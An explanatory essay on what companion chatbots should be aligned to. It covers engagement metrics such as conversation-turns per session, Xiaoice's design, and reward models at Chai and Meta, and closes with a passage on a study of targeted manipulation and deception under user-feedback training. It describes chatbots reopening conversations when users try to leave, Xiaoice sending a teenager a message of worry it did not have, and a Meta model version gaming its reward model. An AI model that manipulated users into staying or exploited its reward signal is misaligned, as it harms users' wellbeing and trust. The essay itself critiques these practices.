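# What a social chatbot with no task should be aligned to

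## What a social chatbot is and why its success is hard to define

A social chatbot is a computer program whose purpose is conversation itself. People talk to it for company, amusement or comfort, and it doesn't have to complete a task, such as booking a ticket or solving a problem, before the conversation is finished. A companion chatbot also offers its user a lasting relationship, usually as a friend or partner with a name and a personality. Well-known examples are Xiaoice, which Microsoft released in China in 2014; Replika, an app in which each user has their own companion; and Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters that other users have written.

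Unlike the makers of most software, the makers of a social chatbot have to decide what its job is before they can check whether it does that job. AI researchers call this decision the choice of an alignment target. For example, a chatbot whose makers want long conversations will answer a user's "goodnight" differently from one whose makers want the user to sleep well.

### How common companion use is

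In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 4% said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% said they use them for emotional support or advice.

Other surveys arrive at much larger numbers, mostly because they count more kinds of use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". This includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when feeling lonely, which is close to Pew's figure. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the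 past year, but only 4% did so daily. Young people seem readier to use the word "companion". Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion.

Much companion use probably happens on general-purpose assistants rather than companion apps. Of the companion users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The survey does not show which chatbot served which purpose, so these figures are only suggestive, but the difference is very large. If a company sells an assistant for office work, some of its customers probably use it as a companion, whether or not the company intended that.

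### Why a chat has no end state

Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, divide conversational programs into task-oriented bots and chitchat bots, and their opening example includes both kinds of conversation. An office worker tells a digital assistant that the weekend was not great, and the assistant remarks that the user sounds depressed and asks what it can do. The worker also asks where sales are falling short of the forecast and has the assistant arrange a meeting with another company's technology chief. Anyone with access to the calendar can check whether the meeting is there, but there is no similar way to check whether the assistant responded well to the bad weekend. A question about the weekend, a joke or a tactful move to business might have been better, depending on the person and the situation.

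Success is easier to define for a booking system because the program needs a fixed set of information to do its job. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers built programs for reserving airline tickets and planning trips. Shum, He and Li observe in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) that these programs performed very well only in domains with "well-defined schemas". A schema is a fixed list of what the program needs to know, such as the cities and the date. One component checks which items are still missing and decides what to do next. The conversation ends once the list is complete and the booking has gone through, so the makers can measure the share of conversations that get that far, which is called the task success rate. They can also count turns and prefer fewer of them, since people want their tickets quickly.

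A chat ends when the user stops, and it is hard to tell from that whether the chat went well. A user who leaves after five minutes may be bored, or may feel better and want to go to bed. If the chat lasts three hours, the user may be having a lovely evening or may have nobody else to talk to. A user who never comes back may have found the chatbot useless or may have started a relationship.

Gao and colleagues formalize the contrast by describing both kinds of bot in terms of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. The task-oriented bot is rewarded for a high task success rate and for using as few turns as possible. The chitchat bot is rewarded for user engagement, which they measure by conversation-turns per session (CPS), so more turns are better.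 The number of turns therefore cannot show by itself whether a conversation went well. That depends on the conversation's purpose, and the purpose of a chat is in dispute.

Users' stated reasons for using a chatbot are an incomplete measure of its success, because they may not reflect the relationships users form with it. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. When asked to pick one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% picked companionship. But when asked to describe in their own words their relationship with the chatbot they used most, 51.0% wrote things like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". A person may come for an interactive story and grow fond of a character in it, though the researchers point out that some of the fondness may be part of the story. A company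 that judged its chatbot by users' stated purpose would be judging most of these relationships as entertainment.

### Earlier yardsticks

For several decades, the usual test of a chatbot was whether it could pass for a person, which left open what makes a conversation good. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. In its common form, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine.

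Histories of chatbots usually start with ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum created at MIT in 1966. It imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a client's statements back as questions. It matched patterns in the user's sentences against hand-written scripts, with no understanding of what they meant. Shum and colleagues note that many of its first users nevertheless believed a real person was answering. They credit a later program, Kenneth Colby's Parry, with being the first to pass the Turing test. The Loebner Prize, a contest based on the test, began in 1990 and offered $100,000 for a program that could pass an extended version.

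Parry also shows that testing whether a chatbot can pass for human is a poor way to judge whether it is good company. Colby designed Parry to behave like a person with paranoia. It kept track of an internal anger level and became hostile when the level rose. The imitation succeeded, but few people would want Parry as a companion.

Later competitions judged programs by whether users enjoyed the conversation, rather than by whether an observer could unmask them. In Amazon's Alexa Prize, university teams built bots for open-ended talk on any subject, and the judging relied on users' ratings and the length of their conversations. A bot called Sounding Board won in 2017. These measures were an improvement because both depend on whether someone liked the conversation. But a rating only records how a user feels when the conversation ends, and judging by length counts every extra minute as approval.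 Neither measures how the user feels the next morning, which matters little for a contest entry but a good deal for a companion that someone talks to every night for two years.

### What an alignment target is, and where it enters a system

Many definitions of alignment depend on the system having a task. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) lists several conceptions of the term. Under the first, an AI system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. A person who types "I'm home" to a companion chatbot has not given it a task. Gabriel's question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suits this case better: should an AI system do what a person intends it to do, or what is good for that person?

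An alignment target is whatever a system's makers intend it to achieve or respect, as distinct from the methods they use to train it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) defines the term more strictly, as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, a formula whose value training then increases. The broader definition is more useful for social chatbots because it also covers rules such as "never claim to be human", which contain no quantity to increase.

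Choosing the target is a separate problem from finding out whether a system meets it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes three problems that are often treated as one: a normative problem (what should the target be?), an epistemic problem (what do people want, and what will an action lead to?) and a dynamic problem (what if the target changes over time?). A companion chatbot raises all three. Its makers may choose the user's happiness as the target and still have no way to tell whether a particular user is happier. The target may also change, since a user who at first wanted jokes may later want a confidant.

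In practice a target gets into a chatbot at four places.

During training, developers score a model's replies and adjust the model so that higher-scoring replies become more likely. This score, called the reward, may be a count, such as the number of turns in a conversation, or the output of a second model that predicts what users will approve of. Any habit that raises the score becomes more frequent, even if nobody stated it as a goal.

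After training, a company usually has several versions of its chatbot and needs a measure to choose between them. Shum and colleagues define conversation-turns per session (CPS) as the success metric for social chatbots in general. Such a measure can shape a product as strongly as training does. If a company trains its models without considering engagement but always keeps the version that people talk to longest, it will probably still have an engaging chatbot after twenty rounds of this selection.

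The third place is the written instructions that a modern chatbot receives along with the conversation, which tell it who to be and how to behave. On Character.AI, these come mostly from the public. Zhang and colleagues describe how users create a character by specifying its name, personality and guidelines for its behaviour. People outside the company therefore set part of the target, and they may want something quite different from what the company wants.

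Finally, filters are programs around the model that check messages and block some of them. AISI describes this kind of monitoring, which catches harmful output before the user sees it, as a common safeguard against misuse such as getting help with weapons. A company that makes companion chatbots can use the same kind of filter on conversations about self-harm. Filters can remove some of the worst replies, but they can't make a conversation good.

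The four can conflict. Imagine a companion app whose character description calls for a caring friend who wants the user to see more of other people. The training reward comes from users' thumbs-up clicks, the company keeps whichever version brings the most people back the next day, and a filter blocks instructions for self-harm. One evening a user writes that they might skip a friend's party and stay in to chat. According to the description, the chatbot should encourage them to go. The thumbs-up reward probably pushes it towards agreeing with them, and the return-visit measure towards making the evening in the app as pleasant as possible. The filter doesn't apply. The company probably advertises only the character description, but reading that would not be enough to know what the chatbot is aligned to.

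### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Two of those four places, the reward and the comparison, need a number. Server logs don't show whether a conversation was good, so companies use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something important but hard to measure. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, describes the problem with proxies. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) gives the common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

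In ordinary conversations, length and quality tend to go together, because people stay with good company and leave bad company. A researcher who only observes conversations can therefore learn something about their quality from their length. But once developers optimise a chatbot for length, they favour anything that makes conversations longer, including things that don't make it better company.

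In an example from Shum and colleagues, a user asks Xiaoice what time it is. The chatbot first replies with something related, to try to learn why the user is asking. It gives the correct time only at the end, then tries to extend the chat by asking whether the user is planning a new trip. Its designers see this as emotional and practical intelligence working together, and the user may well have enjoyed it. There is also no evidence that optimising the number of turns produced this reply. But the turn count rises by the same amount whether the user enjoys the exchange or is in a hurry, so a chatbot that learned from the count alone would learn to delay the answer for everyone.

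The harm depends on how hard the developers optimise for conversation length, which would be highest if the user never left. Gabriel warns that even when a proxy is almost right, its optimum could be disastrous by the standard of the true objective.

### Four candidate targets

Companies and researchers have proposed four main answers to what a social chatbot should aim at.

One measure of success is engagement, on the reasoning that people are free to leave and would not keep using a worthless chatbot. Another is wellbeing, meaning that users' lives go better, even if they end up talking to the chatbot less. Others hold that a chatbot should stay in character, as an actor does, and that the user should judge what the performance is worth. Under the last approach, success is left undefined. The chatbot only has to follow certain rules of conduct, such as not encouraging self-harm, and within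 those rules the user can take the conversation anywhere.

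## Engagement as the target, and how Xiaoice pursued it

Microsoft built Xiaoice to be a companion that people would keep coming back to. Its designers published their reasoning and results, which show in some detail what a team does when it aligns a companion chatbot to engagement.

### The case for engagement

Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group that built Xiaoice, argued in *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (Nautilus, 2016) that "the most important facet of a conversation is the conversation itself". People want to talk and be heard, he wrote, but social media mostly gives them likes and shares, and friends aren't always available. Use of Xiaoice rose close to midnight, when people can feel most alone. If these people lack company, the time they choose to spend with a companion chatbot is fairly direct evidence that it provides some.

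Behaviour is also harder to fake than a rating. A user might click five stars out of politeness, but few people would talk to a program for an hour for that reason. Automatic scores are even easier to fool. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, the main technical account of the system, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) mention a machine-learned metric for judging replies that other researchers fooled simply by reversing the order of the words. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the most reliable test is to release a chatbot and watch how people use it over a long period.

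Another argument for targeting engagement is that it spares a company from deciding how its users should live. "We don't want Xiaoice to become a moral guardian," Li Di, who led the team and later the company, said in Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men*. Someone who would rather spend an evening with a chatbot than with relatives who belittle them probably understands their own situation better than the chatbot's designers do.

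These arguments are good evidence that people who keep using a chatbot get something from it. They are weaker evidence that those people's lives go better, since people also return to things they wish they could give up. Microsoft also has its own reasons to want long conversations. Shum and colleagues describe a chat in which a user tells Rinna, the Japanese version of Xiaoice, that they are hungry. Rinna talks about biscuits for a few turns until the user wants to try a particular kind, then tells the user to ask for a coupon. Rinna achieved a much higher conversion rate (the share of people who go on to buy) for the grocery store offering the coupon than coupon markets or advertising campaigns did. The extra turns were valuable to Microsoft and the store whether or not the user enjoyed the biscuits.

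### Conversation-turns per session

The designers' number for engagement, conversation-turns per session (CPS), is a simple average. If there are $N$ sessions and session $i$ has $T_i$ turns, each made up of a user's message and a reply, then

$$\text{CPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i$$

The right number of turns in a conversation depends on the kind of system. Shum and colleagues expect 1 turn from a web search, 1 to 3 from a personal assistant, 3 to 7 from a program that handles tasks such as travel planning, and 10 or more from a social chatbot.

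The Xiaoice team set out to maximise *expected* CPS, the average over the long run. They estimated it from the conversations of millions of active users, typically over one to six months. They chose such a long period to discourage a specific trick, in which a chatbot lengthens a conversation by replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?", because the user will often explain. Few people want to come back to a chatbot that always does this, so over several months the trick should lower the score. A long average also allows for useful skills that shorten conversations. Xiaoice can turn off a light in one turn, which lowers CPS that evening, but the designers believed that such help builds trust and leads to more conversation later.

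This reasoning is mostly sound, but CPS is not enough on its own because it can rise when users leave. If a chatbot has twelve users who each have one session a day, and ten of them chat for 5 turns while two chat for 50, the CPS is 12.5. If the chatbot becomes so irritating that the ten leave, the CPS rises to 50. The team guarded against this by also tracking the number of active users, which in this example would fall from twelve to two.

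A long average only reveals tricks that people get tired of. If a chatbot's behavior makes users more dependent on it every month, the score will be better over six months than over one evening, and the team would see no reason in the data to remove that behavior.

### Chat as a two-level decision process

Zhou and colleagues describe conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. It assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state, the chosen action and chance. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. For Xiaoice, the state is a summary of the conversation so far, the actions are things it can say or do, and the reward comes from the user's responses.

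The process has two levels because a conversation has parts. At the top level, Xiaoice chooses a skill, such as general chat, talk about music or booking a ticket. At the lower level, that skill picks each reply until its part of the conversation is over. The mathematical term for a top-level choice that covers several steps is an "option". In one published conversation, a man tells Xiaoice he is nervous about a singing competition at work. General chat handles the opening, a music skill takes over at turn 4, a third skill plays him a song at turn 15, and a fourth offers help with concert tickets at turn 18.

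Under this objective, a good reply is one that makes the user less likely to leave, either now or later. Suppose, for simplicity, that every turn earns one point, so a session's total reward is its number of turns, and that the user has the same chance $q$ of leaving after each turn. The expected number of turns is then $1/q$. The first version of Xiaoice had a CPS of 5, which corresponds to a 20% chance of leaving after each reply. The sixth had a CPS of 23, which corresponds to about 4%.

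In practice, the decision process was more a design guide than a training method. Zhou and colleagues say that the value of a single unified model for building the system was still unproven. Xiaoice was a collection of parts, some learned from data and others governed by hand-written rules. The team ran A/B tests on new parts, giving some users the new version and others the old one, and looked mainly at expected CPS and the number of active users. Engagement therefore shaped Xiaoice largely through the team's choice of which parts to keep. Developers of later chatbots went further and trained language models on retention itself.

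### The parts that kept a conversation going

The dialogue manager, Xiaoice's central controller, keeps a record of the conversation and selects the skill that responds. Ordinary text goes to a module called Core Chat, and a photo goes to a skill that comments on images. An extremely negative message can start a skill called Comforting Me for 33 Days, which had run in more than 50 million sessions.

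Within Core Chat, a topic manager decides at every turn whether to change the subject. It switches when Xiaoice has too little to say on the current topic or when the user seems bored; a bland message such as "OK" or "go on" is one sign of boredom. It ranks possible new topics partly by the user's interests and partly by how often other users have taken them up. In a month-long A/B test, the topic manager raised the expected CPS of Core Chat by 0.5.

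In the conversation about the singing competition, Xiaoice brings up a pop singer called Ashin, and the man writes "Ah! Boring". A little later Xiaoice recommends a good night's sleep, and he says he is going to bed. Zhou and colleagues explain that Xiaoice detected he was about to end the conversation and moved to a related topic, one of Ashin's songs. He stayed for at least eight more turns, found the song touching and saved it as a favourite. He may well have been glad that he stayed. But the designers describe both his boredom and his going to bed as signs that the conversation was about to end and needed a new topic.

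Xiaoice's designers were proudest of its empathy module. The module first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with "Ashin". It then builds a profile of the current exchange, including the topic, the user's apparent intention, emotion and opinion, and any information Xiaoice has about their age, job and interests. It uses this profile to produce a second one that describes a fitting reply. If the user is sad, for example, the reply should be sympathetic and also suit Xiaoice's character.

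In a test on the social network Weibo, this module made no significant difference to CPS, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Growth that fast probably had other causes too, but the result suggests that a chatbot that seems to understand people may bring them back without making each conversation longer. The team kept the module and called it the most important feature of the sixth generation, so they did not treat CPS as the only measure of success.

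Core Chat then collects candidate replies from a database of past conversations, a neural network that writes new ones, and a store of sentences taken from lectures and news. About 70% of Xiaoice's replies came from its own earlier conversations. A ranking model scores the candidates, and Xiaoice picks one at random from those that score well enough.

That ranking model learned from examples labeled on a three-point scale. A reply got 0 if it was irrelevant or unsympathetic and likely to end the conversation, 1 if it was acceptable and likely to keep the conversation going, and 2 if it was empathetic, in character and likely to drive the conversation forward. For the message "I have a pain in my stomach", the reply "Have you been drinking hot water?" got a 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got a 2.

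The second reply is warmer, but it also directs a person in pain back to the chat. The scale doesn't separate kindness from conversation length, and it has no rating for a kind reply that ends a conversation. The labels for image comments came even more directly from engagement, because the team calculated the higher ratings from how often users had followed up on a comment. The image skill doubled the expected CPS of conversations that contained pictures.

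### A personality taken from "desired" users

Xiaoice's character also came from data. The team collected conversations between people, covering millions of users, and labelled each user as having a "desired" persona or not, depending on whether their messages contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most users with the desired persona were young and female. The designers therefore gave the Chinese Xiaoice the character of an 18-year-old girl who is dependable, warm and funny. They then kept only the replies in the conversation database that fitted this character.

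The data give a reason for Xiaoice not to swear or bully, but not much of a reason for it to be a teenage girl. A companion doesn't have to be a young woman just because most polite users are. Choosing that persona was not neutral, since 75% of Xiaoice's Chinese users were male, according to Li in Sixth Tone.

Zhou and colleagues, who designed Xiaoice, thought the personality that made it good company could also harm users. They write that no human being could match this "perfect" personality, so users might form unrealistic expectations and become addicted after chatting for a very long time.

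### The results

Zhou and colleagues report the following figures for each generation of Xiaoice.

| Generation | Launch | Average CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

The project succeeded by its own measure. The average conversation became more than four times as long in about two years, then stayed about that long while the number of users more than quadrupled. The designers note that this length held even though they were adding household tasks that shorten conversations. For comparison, they report 14.6 turns for the latest Amazon Alexa systems of the time and, from their own study, 9 turns for conversations between people. The comparison with people is less impressive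 than it sounds, because both people in a conversation can get tired or have other things to do.

The figure of 660 million also needs care, because Zhou and colleagues use "active users" to mean subscribed users, and a subscriber may have used Xiaoice once and never returned. Three years later, Chen (2021) reported 150 million users in China, along with the claim that Xiaoice accounted for 60% of all conversations between people and AI worldwide. All these figures predate ChatGPT.

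The longest session on record, in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. The American version had a session of almost 24 hours and the Japanese version one of 17 hours. The team checked with these users that they were people and not bots. Shum and colleagues cite the high CPS and the long sessions as evidence of Xiaoice's value in users' daily lives. It seems at least as likely that a person who types to a chatbot for 29 hours is unwell or in some kind of trouble.

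### Two published conversations

The designers chose to publish several conversations as examples of success, so these show what the team considered good behaviour.

The first begins with a new user asking whether Xiaoice is human. It replies that he'll know after chatting with it more. When he asks whether it is an AI chatbot, it answers, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you". The first reply makes an honest answer conditional on more conversation, which is what the metric rewards, though neither reply is a lie and he had more or less guessed the truth already. Later in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues write that "we should never confuse users" about whether they are talking to a machine. But Wang reported in Nautilus that many people didn't realise Xiaoice wasn't human until ten minutes into the conversation, and he presented this as a sign of how human it seemed.

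The other conversation began at about half past midnight on 13 July 2016. A woman waiting for a late train tells Xiaoice that she is exhausted and says good night. Xiaoice replies that it isn't sleepy yet, and she admits that she isn't either. It then suggests that they both go to bed, and they say goodbye. She resumes the conversation to say that she is glad it's there. When she writes "Seriously, good night", Xiaoice answers that it's almost time to say good morning. Soon afterwards it asks if she sometimes feels lonely. When she says that people can lie to themselves and that it may be time for bed, Xiaoice asks how people lie to themselves. They go on to talk about love and her hopes for a boyfriend. She finally leaves after 34 turns and 31 minutes, and this time Xiaoice tells her to sleep tight.

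The designers consider this conversation a success. They say Xiaoice noticed a change in the user's mood, asked questions instead of ending the chat, and helped her recover her confidence after a breakup. They may be right, since she complimented Xiaoice several times, and a good friend might also have kept her talking that night. But at least three times when she tried to leave, Xiaoice's reply reopened the conversation. Her 34 turns counted as a better result than the average of 23, and would have even if the chat had only kept her awake for an extra half hour.

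There is no evidence that the pursuit of CPS produced these particular replies, and Xiaoice did not always behave this way. In a later session, the first user tells it to go to sleep, it protests a little, and they both say good night. But with CPS as its target, the team had no measure that would count against replies like the earlier ones.

### The timeout

Zhou and colleagues put some limits on engagement. They set a 30-minute timeout on each session "for the sake of the user's health," which forces users to take short breaks during exceptionally long conversations. They also say that Xiaoice can suggest going to bed if a user tries to start a long conversation at two in the morning.

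The timeout is a behavioural constraint, a rule that applies regardless of the target, and it works against the metric. At the pace of the 29-hour session, half an hour contains about 120 turns, so the timeout would split that conversation into about 60 shorter ones. It would hardly affect most people, because a session of 23 turns takes about 6 minutes at that pace and about 21 minutes at the pace of the woman at the station. The rule therefore did the company little harm on average, and a user who wanted to continue could do so after a short break. It limits exhaustion within one night but does not address the situation of a person who comes back every night for a year.

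The designers knew about that second problem. They ask whether a user should stay in control even when she seems likely to harm herself over time by cutting herself off from everyone but Xiaoice. Their principle is that users stay in control unless they may harm themselves or others. They also write that Xiaoice can never replace a human companion and should help people connect with one another, for instance through its group activities. These are sensible aims, but none of the team's evaluation measures would have shown whether Xiaoice met them.

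### Two users with the same score

An invented example shows how much expected CPS can leave out. Mei and Jun both use a companion chatbot for three months.

| | Mei | Jun |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 60 | 360 |
| Total turns | 1,380 | 8,280 |
| CPS | 23 | 23 |
| Evenings a week with friends, before | 2 | 3 |
| Evenings a week with friends, after | 3 | 0 |

Mei talks to the chatbot on the bus home. She uses it to practise difficult conversations, including one with her sister, and she sees more of her friends than before. Jun talks to it four times a day and has stopped answering his friends' messages. Both have a CPS of 23, and each counts as one active user.

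The company could tell Mei and Jun apart by their total turns, but if it measured engagement that way, Jun would count as the greater success. And if Jun had the same 60 sessions as Mei, no count of turns, sessions or return visits would distinguish them, because the difference is in what happens when they are not using the app.

The average also gives more weight to Jun, who has six times as many sessions as Mei. Suppose the team tests a clingier version of the chatbot. Mei finds it tiresome and her sessions fall to 20 turns, while Jun's rise to 26. The overall average goes from 23 to just over 25. Both remain active users, so the team would adopt the new version, even though it suits Jun, who is withdrawing, better than Mei, who is doing well.

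Jun may have already been depressed and turned to the chatbot because of it, so none of this proves that the chatbot caused his withdrawal. Researchers have begun to test for causation in trials, but a company that looks only at expected CPS would have no reason to do so.

### What happened to Xiaoice and its users

Reporters found people who resemble Mei, people who resemble Jun, and some who resemble both. The New York Times' *For Sympathetic Ear, More Chinese Turn to Smartphone Program* (2015) described people turning to Xiaoice when they were heartbroken. Chen quotes a 26-year-old woman who said that therapy was expensive and not necessarily effective, and that unloading her troubles on Xiaoice relieved a lot of pressure.

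Sixth Tone has published the most detailed accounts. A young man, Ming Xuan, stood on a rooftop and wrote to Xiaoice that he was about to kill himself. Five minutes later it answered, "No matter what happens, I'll always be there", and he stepped down. He believes it saved his life. Two years later he still called it his girlfriend, though he also hoped to meet someone and was reading books about how to do so. Another user started at 16 and had long conversations with it night after night. Once, when he didn't write as usual, Xiaoice messaged him first to say that it was very worried and to ask him to write when he was free. A third user said nobody else talked to him.

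A journalist selected these few striking cases, so they can't show how common such attachment was. But they do suggest that the engagement could both help and harm users. It may have saved Ming's life. The worried message to the teenager is more troubling, because it expressed a worry that Xiaoice didn't have and pressured him to return.

Li said that AI partners were meant only as a "rebound", a support for people who were still looking for a human partner. Many users saw it differently. Success by Li's description would mean that people eventually needed Xiaoice less, which would count as a loss on both of the team's main measures.

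Users' attachment also made them vulnerable to changes in the product. Tencent removed Xiaoice from its messaging app WeChat six days after the 2014 launch, according to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (2014), and Microsoft revived it on Weibo about a month later. It disappeared from another Tencent app, QQ, in 2017 and from WeChat again in 2019, after several scandals over sexual and political conversations. The developers responded with what Li called "an enormous filter system", which kept Xiaoice off such subjects and, he admitted, made it "dumber". Some long-standing users felt betrayed. One wrote, in a complaint Ming collected from a fan group, that the company had used them as tools to make Xiaoice smart and was now taking her away.

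Microsoft turned Xiaoice into a separate company in July 2020, but the company did not become a leader in the large language models that followed. In *独家对话“小冰之父”* (2026), an interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Li says that the controlling shareholder stopped his team from training such models in China, and that he lost his position in a struggle over the company after eleven years on the project. Xiaoice's main companion app has since closed. Li has founded a new company, and he now wants a business to be guided by the cost of its computing chips relative to its revenue.

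Chinese regulators have turned against part of what Xiaoice was built to do. Sixth Tone reports that new rules, in force since 15 July 2026, ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". ByteDance and Alibaba dropped the companion features of their main chatbots the day the rules took effect. The ban is aimed at what happened to Jun, but if a company closes a whole service to comply, Mei loses the chatbot too. Fu (2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend without a chance to say goodbye. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years.

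## What language models learn when rewarded for approval and retention

Xiaoice's team used engagement mostly to decide which parts of the system to keep. Developers who build chatbots on large language models can also use engagement to score each reply. A model can answer the same message in thousands of ways, and these scores let developers make the high-scoring kinds of answer more common without knowing why those answers score well.

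### How a chat log becomes a reward

Training requires ratings of individual replies, and users rarely give them. But the logs show whether users write back, press a button to get a different answer, click a heart, or return the next day. A developer can write a short program that converts one of these signals into a label. For example, a reply might get a 1 if the user answered it and a 0 if the conversation stopped there.

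The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the label from the text. If $r$ is a reply, $c$ is the conversation before it and $y$ is the label, the reward model estimates

$$R(r, c) = P(y = 1 \mid r, c)$$

which in this example is the probability that the user will write back. After training, it can score replies that no user has ever seen.

Developers commonly use the score in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes several candidate replies and the app sends the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the chatbot until it tends to write high-scoring replies on the first attempt.

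These labels are attractive because they cost almost nothing, whereas human annotators are slow and expensive. But they are crude. A reply gets a 0 if the user stops because the bus has arrived, and a 1 if the user answers "why are you being so weird?" Much of this noise averages out over millions of conversations, but the error on goodbyes doesn't. A good goodbye ends the conversation, so a label that depends on whether the user wrote back counts nearly every good goodbye as a failure.

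### Chai's experiments

The best-documented early example comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its logs and tested them on its users.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The team trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. The reward models were smaller, and those in the company's month-long test had 124 million parameters. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest, so the reward changed which replies users saw but not the chatbot itself.

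The team tried three kinds of label. A reply counted as good under the first if the user continued the conversation, and under the second if the user did not press the button for another answer. The third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Ratings were the least useful, probably because 84% of them were four stars out of four.

The team ran A/B tests of the chatbot with and without a reward model and compared the mean number of user messages per session, which is nearly the same measure as Xiaoice's CPS. A reward model trained on 24 million examples made conversations about 50% longer, and each tenfold increase in data added roughly 11 percentage points to that gain.

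They also ran a longer test on new users and counted how many were still using the app on day 30. All figures below are relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least, which is a good reason not to treat "engagement" as a single quantity. A user who asks for a different reply is complaining about the first one, so a model that avoids such requests is probably avoiding bad replies. But a message that users answer may have been delightful, confusing or annoying.

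The reported margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is fairly convincing, but the gap between the second and third could be chance. Irvine and colleagues measured what people did in the app, so their results can't show whether those who stayed were glad they did. This hardly mattered to the company, because its stated aim was an engaging and entertaining chatbot.

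### The same method at Meta

Meta has since used a more elaborate version of this process for the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers fifteen versions of the model behind these characters, eight of them from after the public launch in July 2024. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used some of those predictions to choose training examples.

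Meta tested each new version for seven days and measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which a user engages, and depth is the amount of engagement among users who engage at least once. Like CPS, depth can rise when lighter users leave, but breadth would then fall. Seven of the eight versions raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Version 12 was the exception. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high rate. But when Meta released it to users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to write replies that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

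This is an example of Goodhart's law, and Meta caught it because it could compare the reward model's predictions with actual engagement. That check would not catch a version that raised engagement by making users miserable. To catch that, Meta would need to compare engagement with another measure, such as users' wellbeing, and seven days would probably be too short.

A different team at Meta rewarded "love" reactions instead of continued conversation, and the resulting chatbot was almost the opposite of clingy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI assistant would give a reply a "love" reaction, which users did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the assistant, changing only the weight on this prediction and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety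 fixed.

The version with the highest weight received 28% more love reactions than the version with none. It was more cheerful and said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the moderate weight and 2.8% at the highest. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the assistant answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

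Han and colleagues found the reason in their data. People often give a heart to a warm closing message, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The training made the model write such messages even when the user had only just arrived. Meta did not want this, and a company that wanted long conversations would have wanted it even less, so it is good evidence that the reward itself can change how a chatbot behaves at the end of a conversation.

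### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Chai and Meta mostly published averages over many users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if a small group of users rewards harmful replies and everyone else rewards good ones.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model that behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round, it talked to users simulated by a language model, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it on those ratings and repeated the process with the new model.

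The experiments used four settings. In one, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In another, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The other two involve advice about a risky choice and questions about politics.

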